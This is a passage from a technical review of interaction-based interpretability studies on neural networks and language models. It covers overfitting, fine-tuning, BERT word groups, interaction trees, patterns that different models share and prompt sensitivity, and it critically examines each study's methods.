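The 2024 paper on the two phases instead compared the average effects over training images with those over test images for each set order. The two became less similar as the order rose. Noise could cause some of this decline, since effects of larger sets combine more outputs. The paper also gave 0.17 per cent of the training images wrong labels, and the networks used interactions of much higher order for these images than for the others.

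Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* that the strength of generalizable interactions falls steadily with order (the number of input variables involved), while the strength of non-generalizable ones peaks at middle orders. They tested this on VGG-11, VGG-16, AlexNet and BERT-Medium. Just before a gap opened between training and test loss, interaction strength fell with order. The difference between this distribution and later ones was largest at middle orders.

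This fits the hypothesis but doesn't test it very directly. Cheng and colleagues subtract the total strengths at each order and don't check which individual interactions carry over to test images. Their reading is right only if networks learn mostly generalizable interactions before the gap opens and mostly non-generalizable ones afterwards. But the paper that first described the second phase reports that test accuracy kept rising during it, so the later interactions must include useful ones.

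### Fine-tuning language models

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use the same tools in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* to study why supervised fine-tuning sometimes improves a language model and sometimes makes it worse. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue to train a finished model on example prompts with the desired answers.

They fine-tuned five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters using LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. They trained Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and two Qwen2.5 models on recognizing emotions in short texts, the two Qwen models on legal reasoning, and Gemma-3-4B on general instructions. The input variables were words from the prompt, and the output was the summed log odds of the words in the target answer.

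At each step, they sort the interactions into three types. Removed interactions were salient before fine-tuning but no longer are. Preserved interactions have been salient throughout. New interactions are all the others that are salient at that step.

Most of the removed interactions disappeared within about the first 1,000 training steps. The removed interactions mostly involved many words, and their positive and negative effects nearly cancelled. An interaction counted as generalizable if it also occurred in a language model with a different architecture, and almost none of the removed ones did. The preserved interactions involved few words, and in most cases more than half of their total effect was shared with the other model. The few new interactions that appeared early were fairly generalizable. Many more appeared later, as the gap between training and test loss widened, and these were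 much like the removed ones.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly removes noise and rarely teaches a model reliable new patterns. When they predicted the answers from one type of interaction at a time, the preserved interactions and the new ones that appeared early gave a lower test loss than the removed ones or the new ones that appeared late.

The definitions account for part of the contrast. An interaction counts as preserved only if it stays above the threshold at every step, which favours strong and stable interactions. One that drops below the threshold and returns counts as new. Weak interactions near the threshold will therefore be concentrated among the removed and new ones, even if fine-tuning only shifts all effects slightly at random. A control that changes the weights at random by the same amount would show how much of the pattern is specific to fine-tuning.

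The paper suggests using interactions to decide when to stop fine-tuning, and argues that very large fine-tuning datasets may add little. Its main experiments don't test this rule by comparing a model stopped at the suggested point with one trained for longer. Any test should also include the usual method of stopping when the loss on held-out data stops falling, which takes far less computation than measuring interactions. The figure of 1,000 steps isn't a general guide, because how much a model learns per step depends on the batch size and learning rate.

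### Weak middle orders and strong middle orders

These results seem to contradict the U-shaped strength profile because they concern set order rather than context order and combine effects differently. The two-phase studies find the strongest interactions at middle set orders before training. Deng and colleagues found the weakest interactions at middle context orders throughout training, and Wu and colleagues found the same in untrained networks. Middle orders have the most contexts and the most sets. Random effects therefore cancel best there in I^(m), which is an average over contexts, but add up to the most there in the strength at a set order, which is a sum of absolute values over sets.

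A table of independent random outputs, which has a U-shaped profile, also has this middle peak. For ten variables, the typical size of I^(m) is proportional to 1/√C(8,m). The total strength at set order k is proportional to C(10,k)·2^(k/2), because there are C(10,k) sets and each set's effect combines 2ᵏ outputs. In the table, the largest value in each column is 1.

| Order | Context order: typical interaction of a pair | Set order: total strength of all sets |
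|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 10 | – | 0.02 |

The first of the two-phase papers derives the middle peak from a slightly different assumption, that the effects of all sets are random and equally large on average. The total strength of the sets of k variables is then proportional to C(n,k). But this assumption would make I^(m) grow steadily with the context order, which isn't what Wu and colleagues measured in untrained networks. It also conflicts with the later model, where the noise doubles with each added variable. Independent noise in the outputs explains both profiles better.

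The findings are compatible in trained networks too. Suppose that in the second phase a network with ten variables learns a pattern of five. The pattern affects the interaction between two of its variables only when the context contains the other three. That happens in 7 per cent of contexts of four variables, 36 per cent of contexts of six and all contexts of eight. A new pattern of middle set order therefore mostly raises the right-hand end of the U and leaves the middle low.

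### Does high order cause overfitting?

The clearest evidence of a causal link between overfitting and high-order interactions comes from training on wrong labels. A network has to memorize an image to fit a wrong label, and it does so with stronger interactions among more variables. This is evidence that overfitting strengthens high-order interactions, but not that they cause overfitting.

Experiments that change the interactions directly give mixed results. The interaction loss usually improved accuracy, but dropout weakened the interactions of VGG-11 without any benefit. The networks that Deng and colleagues steered towards high context orders had larger loss gaps but not lower accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the newsgroup experiment, networks did best with less dropout when the correct answer depended on more variables, so suppressing large interactions can do harm when the correct answer depends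 on them.

More plausibly, high-order interactions are harder to learn correctly, because there are more sets of variables to choose from, each complete pattern is rarer in the data, and the measured effect is noisier. A large interaction is therefore more likely to be spurious than a small one when data is limited, but not necessarily when there is enough data.

The loss gap is also a poor sign of harmful overfitting, because it widens whenever the training loss falls faster than the test loss, even if both are still improving. Stopping training as soon as the gap opened would miss the later gains in test accuracy.

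Training a network on a stream of new examples, each used only once, would distinguish between the two explanations. The network would have no fixed training set to memorize, so the usual gap between training and test loss could not open. If its interactions still grew from low to high set order, the second phase would be a normal part of learning complex patterns, and overfitting would occur when the network ran out of new data before it had learned them.

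## Word groups and shared patterns in language models

Text is convenient for testing interaction measures because its input variables are words, and readers can judge whether a group of words belongs together. In early studies, Zhang's group looked for such word groups in text classifiers. More recently, researchers have studied whether large language models share the same patterns, and whether these patterns persist when the prompt changes slightly.

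### Word groups in BERT

Zhang and colleagues measured the interaction significance T([A]) in five text networks: BERT, an earlier language model called ELMo, an LSTM, a convolutional network and a Transformer. The movie reviews came from the SST-2 dataset and the grammar task from the CoLA dataset.

Zhang and colleagues also examined the coalitions that the search found in randomly chosen runs of words for BERT trained on SST-2. A noun phrase or short clause usually stayed together in one coalition. Longer runs tended to split at conjunctions and punctuation marks. When several adjectives and adverbs modified a phrase, they usually formed one coalition and the phrase formed another. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these groups fit the sentences' syntactic structure.

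The evidence consists of about 30 example sentences, with no count of how often the coalitions matched a phrase. The method also allows only consecutive words in a coalition, so even random groups would often look like phrases. If a coin toss decided whether to join each pair of neighboring words, a three-word phrase would stay together a quarter of the time.

### Interactions in the middle of the network

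T can also describe a layer inside the network. Such a layer produces a long list of numbers, while v has to be a single number, so Zhang and colleagues use

v(S) = ⟨f_N, f_S⟩ / ‖f_N‖

Here f_N is the layer's list for the complete sentence, and f_S is its list when only the words in S are visible. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The length of f_N, written ‖f_N‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result measures how far f_S extends in the direction of f_N. If f_N is (3, 4), its length is 5, and v(N) is 25/5 = 5. A masked sentence with f_S = (3, 0) scores 9/5 = 1.8, and one with f_S = (4, −3) scores 0 because f_S is at right angles to f_N.

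In BERT, T rose with depth, which Zhang and colleagues take to mean that the network builds up its word groups gradually. Some rise is inevitable, because T is 0 before the first layer. At that point, each word's numbers don't depend on the other words, so v is a sum of separate contributions. T also depends on the scale of a layer's numbers, since doubling them all doubles v and T without changing how the words combine. Dividing by ‖f_N‖² instead would remove this effect, because v(N) would be 1 in every layer.

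### A misclassified review

The two partitions behind T can help examine an error. One SST-2 sentence calls a film a "humorless horror movie" but then praises its "straight-ahead approach to creepiness". The sentence is labeled positive, but BERT classified it as negative.

Zhang and colleagues ran the search on two sets of words from this sentence. The partition with the highest total kept "humorless horror movie" together, which they identify as the pattern that led BERT to the wrong answer. The partition with the lowest total kept the words of praise together, a pattern that favours the correct answer.

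This interpretation is correct only if v is the score for "negative", the class that BERT chose. The paper's general definition uses the score for the true class, which would reverse the roles of the two partitions.

The result suggests that "humorless", "horror" and "movie" add more to the negative score together than separately, but it doesn't establish that they caused the error. Each word's separate contribution counts equally in every partition, so another word in the sentence, such as "morose", could have mattered more without affecting the result. Masking the phrase and checking whether the prediction changes would be a more direct test.

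### Building a tree of interactions

In the interaction-tree paper, Zhang and colleagues arrange all the words of a sentence in a tree. They start with single words and repeatedly merge two neighbouring groups until only one group is left, which takes n − 1 steps for n words. At each step, they calculate the following ratio for every pair of neighbouring groups a and b, and merge the pair with the highest value:

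r(a,b) = |B(a,b)| / (|B(a,b)| + |B(a′,a)| + |B(b,b′)| + |φ(a)| + |φ(b)|)

As before, B(a,b) is B of the union of groups a and b, minus B of each group. The group to the left of a is a′, and the group to the right of b is b′. φ is a group's Shapley value when the group is treated as a single player. A pair therefore merges early if its interaction is strong compared with the groups' own contributions and their interactions with other neighbours.

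Suppose that the toy network v = 3·x₁x₂ − 2·x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ reads a sentence of four words. The interactions between neighbours are 2, −1 and 0, so the ratios are

- r(1,2) = 2 / (2 + 1 + 5/6 + 5/6) = 0.43
- r(2,3) = 1 / (1 + 2 + 0 + 5/6 + 2/3) = 0.22
- r(3,4) = 0

Words 1 and 2 merge first. In the next step, the ratio for {1,2} and word 3 is 1/(1 + 0 + 2 + 2/3) = 0.27, while the ratio for words 3 and 4 is still 0, so word 3 joins the group. Word 4 joins last.

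Each node of the tree also records the interactions that the merger leaves out. For the first merger, the interaction with the outer neighbour is 1/4.67, or 21 per cent, of the denominator. Another ratio compares the effects of sets that span both groups with the changes inside each group. When word 3 joins {1,2}, these are −2 and +1, so the ratio, using absolute values, is 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3.

The interactions at the nodes sum to B for the whole sentence, here 2 − 1 + 0 = 1. Every tree over the same words has the same sum, so the sum can't show whether a tree is good.

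### How the trees compare with grammar

In the phrase "a wildly inconsistent emotional experience", the word "emotional" favours a positive classification on its own, but after it merges with "inconsistent", the pair favours a negative one. Zhang and colleagues found that trees for SST-2 often joined words with opposite sentiments in the first few steps. On CoLA, BERT's trees usually combined noun phrases first and added the subject almost last, while the Transformer's trees tended to join neighbouring words one after another.

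To test whether the phrases in the trees affected the networks' predictions, the researchers moved the words of the most important phrase in each sentence to random positions and measured how much the probability of the predicted class fell. In all five networks, it fell more than it did for phrases from HEDGE, an earlier method that splits sentences from the top down. The difference was small for BERT, where the probability fell by 0.037 compared with 0.033 for HEDGE. A fair comparison needs phrases of similar length, because scattering a long phrase disturbs a sentence more than scattering a short one.

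Zhang and colleagues then compared the trees with the output of an automatic parser. The F1 score in the table is 100 if two trees contain exactly the same word groups and 0 if they have none in common.

| Source of the tree | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 36.06 | 17.67 |
| ELMo | 15.38 | 16.72 |
| Convolutional network | 15.19 | 11.69 |
| LSTM | 12.65 | 29.06 |
| Transformer | 3.45 | 23.49 |
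| Random merging | 15.12 | 16.32 |
| Always merging from the right | 60.46 | 47.35 |

The best match came from a rule that does not use the network. It joins the last two words and then adds one word at a time from right to left, which suits the structure of many English sentences. On CoLA, where the task depends on grammar, BERT did much better than random merging, but the other four networks did not. On SST-2, BERT was barely better than random merging.

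Zhang and colleagues conclude that the interactions in a network are "not quite related to the syntactic structure". This is hard to reconcile with the claim about BERT's coalitions, which concerned the same kind of network and the same dataset. The methods differ, since the trees use absolute values and the partitions depend on whether a merger raises or lowers the score. Still, a score over many sentences is stronger evidence than a selection of examples. A network that only has to judge sentiment also has little need to group words by grammar.

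### Patterns that two models share

Most studies of large language models fit AND-OR terms to the log odds of one target token. They use about ten words from the prompt as variables and leave the other words visible.

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of models in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, drawing on a set of 16 that ranged from BERT-large to models with about 14 billion parameters. Their prompts were the beginnings of 20 sentences from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia. For each pair of models, they chose a target token that both ranked highly, then ran each model on all 1,024 ways of masking ten words. In one example, the words "strong" and "spatial" together raised the score for "variation" by 0.87.

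A term is shared if it is salient in both models and has the same sign in both. Between 2 and 22 terms were shared, and between 58 and 78 were found in only one model. The shared terms were stronger, involved fewer words and mostly pushed the score in the same direction. The effects of the other terms largely cancelled each other out.

To measure how much the shared terms matter, Lou and colleagues calculate

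κ = |total of shared effects| / (|total of shared effects| + |total of other effects|)

κ was between 60.99 and 77.46 per cent for the models they describe as advanced, including Qwen3-8B, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and lower for BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and Falcon-7B. They suggest that advanced models may be converging on a common set of patterns.

However, κ only counts what remains after positive and negative effects cancel. Suppose the shared effects add up to 3, while the others are +10 and −9. Then κ is 3/(3 + 1) = 75 per cent, although the shared effects make up only 3 of the 22 points of absolute effect. The comparison also puts BERT and RoBERTa at a disadvantage, because they learned to fill gaps using the words on both sides, not to continue a text.

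The counts are consistent with 80 salient terms per model. If each model's 80 terms were drawn at random from the roughly 2,000 possible terms, two models would share about three, one or two of them with the same sign. So 22 shared terms is far more than expected by chance, but two is not. Chance overlap is larger if the salient terms mostly involve few words. Ten words have only 100 terms with one or two words, so if each model had 40 salient terms among those 100, two models would share about 16 by chance, eight of them with the same sign.

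Some of the differences between models may also come from the fitting procedure. Two fits that Chen and colleagues made to the same BERT network overlapped by only 21 per cent, compared with 28 per cent (22 out of 80) between the different models here. The two studies used different networks and prompts, but fitting each model twice would show how many of the apparently unshared terms are specific to one model.

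In their August 2026 paper on symbolic patterns, Zhang and colleagues report a similar result for two pairs of models: Qwen2.5-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and Phi-4 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. In both pairs, the shared proportion was highest for terms with one or two variables, so part of the agreement concerns single words rather than combinations. The researchers draw no strong conclusions about terms with eight to ten variables because these were very rare.

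### What agreement between models means

Two models may share terms because they learned from similar text, react similarly to masking, or work similarly internally.

The simplest explanation for the agreement is that the models were trained on similar text. If "strong" and "spatial" often appear before "variation", any good predictor has to reflect that. This would also explain why better models agree more, since they fit the same language more closely. A simple statistical model that only counts which words occur together could test this explanation. If its terms matched those of the language models as well as theirs match each other, the agreement would reveal little about how language models in particular make predictions.

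Masking could contribute to the overlap between the models' terms because both receive the same masked sentences. Both may become less certain when important words disappear, whatever those words mean. One useful control would be to replace the missing words with other plausible words and check whether the models still share the same terms. Another would be to compare one model's terms for one prompt with the other model's terms for a different prompt, matching the words by position, because any overlap couldn't come from the meaning of the words.

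AND-OR terms depend only on the outputs, so they can't establish the most interesting possibility, that the networks share a mechanism. For example, one network could multiply x₁ by x₂ while another takes the smaller of the two. When each input is 0 or 1, the results are identical, so both networks have the same AND term. To compare mechanisms, researchers would have to change the activity inside the networks and see whether both respond the same way.

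DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained further on the output of a larger model, so its agreement with Llama-3-8B may partly reflect their shared origin. But Lou and colleagues also found high values of κ between models from different families, so a shared origin can't explain all of the agreement.

### Changing a prompt without changing its meaning

A language model may change its answer when only the formatting of a question changes. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined whether reformatting also affects the interactions. They tested 50 open models with up to 72 billion parameters on ARC and MMLU, two collections of multiple-choice questions. They put each question in five templates that differed in small details, such as "Answers:" versus "ANSWERS:" or "A." versus "A)". The variables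 were the words of the question and its options, and v was the log odds of the correct answer.

For a term with effect a in one template and b in another, the sensitivity is

|a − b| / ((|a| + |b|)/2)

Their interaction-based prompt sensitivity averages this over all terms that are salient in at least one of the two templates, then over pairs of templates and questions. Before comparing templates, they rescale the effects in each so that the largest absolute value is 1.

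One question asks which of four animals does not lay eggs. The effect of "lay" and "eggs" changed only from 0.6242 to 0.6076, a sensitivity of 0.03. The effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" changed from 0.5175 to −0.0594, a sensitivity of 2, the highest possible value.

The models' averages ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. When changing the template altered the answer, about half of the salient terms changed sign, and only 2.7 to 6.8 per cent kept both their sign and roughly their size. Most terms were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. Qin and colleagues see this as instability that comparing answers would miss.

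These numbers are close to what two unrelated lists of effects would produce. If the signs were random, half of the terms would change sign. If the sizes were also unrelated and followed, for example, an exponential distribution, the average sensitivity would be about 1.5. Either the patterns really differ this much between templates, or many of the extracted terms are noise. Zhang and colleagues also mention noise in their study of fine-tuning. Fitting the terms twice to the same outputs, from different starting values, would show how much sensitivity arises without any change to the prompt.

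The formula also exaggerates some changes. Any change of sign scores 2, even one from 0.11 to −0.001. Because of the rescaling, a change in one effect can also change the scores of all the others. If only the largest effect doubles, the rescaled values of the others halve, and each scores about 0.67 even though the effect itself hasn't changed.

The ranking of the models is more reliable than the scores themselves. Models with lower sensitivity gave the same answer across templates more often, and the ranking hardly changed when Qin and colleagues varied the threshold for salient terms. They identify four factors that go with lower sensitivity:

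- Size. Among the Qwen2.5 instruction models, sensitivity fell from 1.684 with 0.5 billion parameters to 1.565 with 7 billion and 1.268 with 72 billion. In the OLMo-2 series it barely moved between 7 and 32 billion, from 1.629 to 1.623.
- Fine-tuning on instructions. Llama-3-8B scored 1.655 before it and 1.473 after it. Almost all the other pairs showed a fall too.
- A dense design, in which all parameters take part in every calculation. Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 1.483, while Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, scored 1.580. There were only four such matched pairs, and their training may have differed in other ways.
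- Worked examples in the prompt. The first example usually made the biggest difference. This test used the two templates that had differed most without examples, so part of the fall may be a return to more typical values.

All four factors mainly stabilized terms with few words. Terms with many words were the most sensitive and hardly improved. Qin and colleagues suggest that stable low-order interactions are easier for a model to learn. Another possible explanation is that noise dominates the terms with many words, where it accumulates most, so better training would do little to stabilize them.

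Qin and colleagues reached the same conclusions with open-ended instructions, mainly on Llama-2 models, including when they paraphrased or reordered the instruction. Paraphrasing makes the comparison less exact because it changes the variables. In one example, "bald or balding" became "losing their hair or bald", so the analyst had to decide which phrases corresponded.

### Ten words at a time

Each additional word doubles the number of runs, so the 13 words of the question about eggs require 8,192 runs, and 30 words would require more than a billion. An analysis of ten words in a 5,000-word prompt leaves the other 4,990 visible in every run.

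Those background words still influence the result. If variable 3 of the toy network is always present, the output becomes x₁x₂ + x₄. The analysis then finds an effect of 1 for variables 1 and 2, but doesn't show that this is the sum of two effects, 3 and −2. In the open-ended experiments, Qin and colleagues left common function words in the background, using a standard list that includes "not". The analysis therefore can't show how these words change the effects of the others.

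Analysts can cover more text by treating phrases or whole sentences as single variables, but this hides the interactions within each phrase or sentence. Faster methods such as SPEX can handle more variables, but the comparisons between models didn't use them, so it is unknown whether models also share interactions between distant parts of a long document.

Many models write out a long chain of steps before they answer, which makes interactions harder to measure. If the analyst leaves these steps in the model's input, masking words in the prompt may hardly change the final token, even though those words determined the steps. If the model instead writes new steps for every masked prompt, analyzing ten words requires 1,024 complete answers, and random differences between them add noise. Lou and colleagues included a model designed for step-by-step reasoning, but only measured how it continued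 a sentence. They acknowledge that their results may not describe multi-step reasoning or long answers.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models via Interactions* (2026), which concerns training smaller models on the output of larger ones, scores the probability of a whole correct answer instead of one token. The score therefore also reflects prompt words that only matter later in the answer. But it still measures the probability of one fixed text, so if masking a word leads the model to the same conclusion through a different text, the score falls as if the model had failed.
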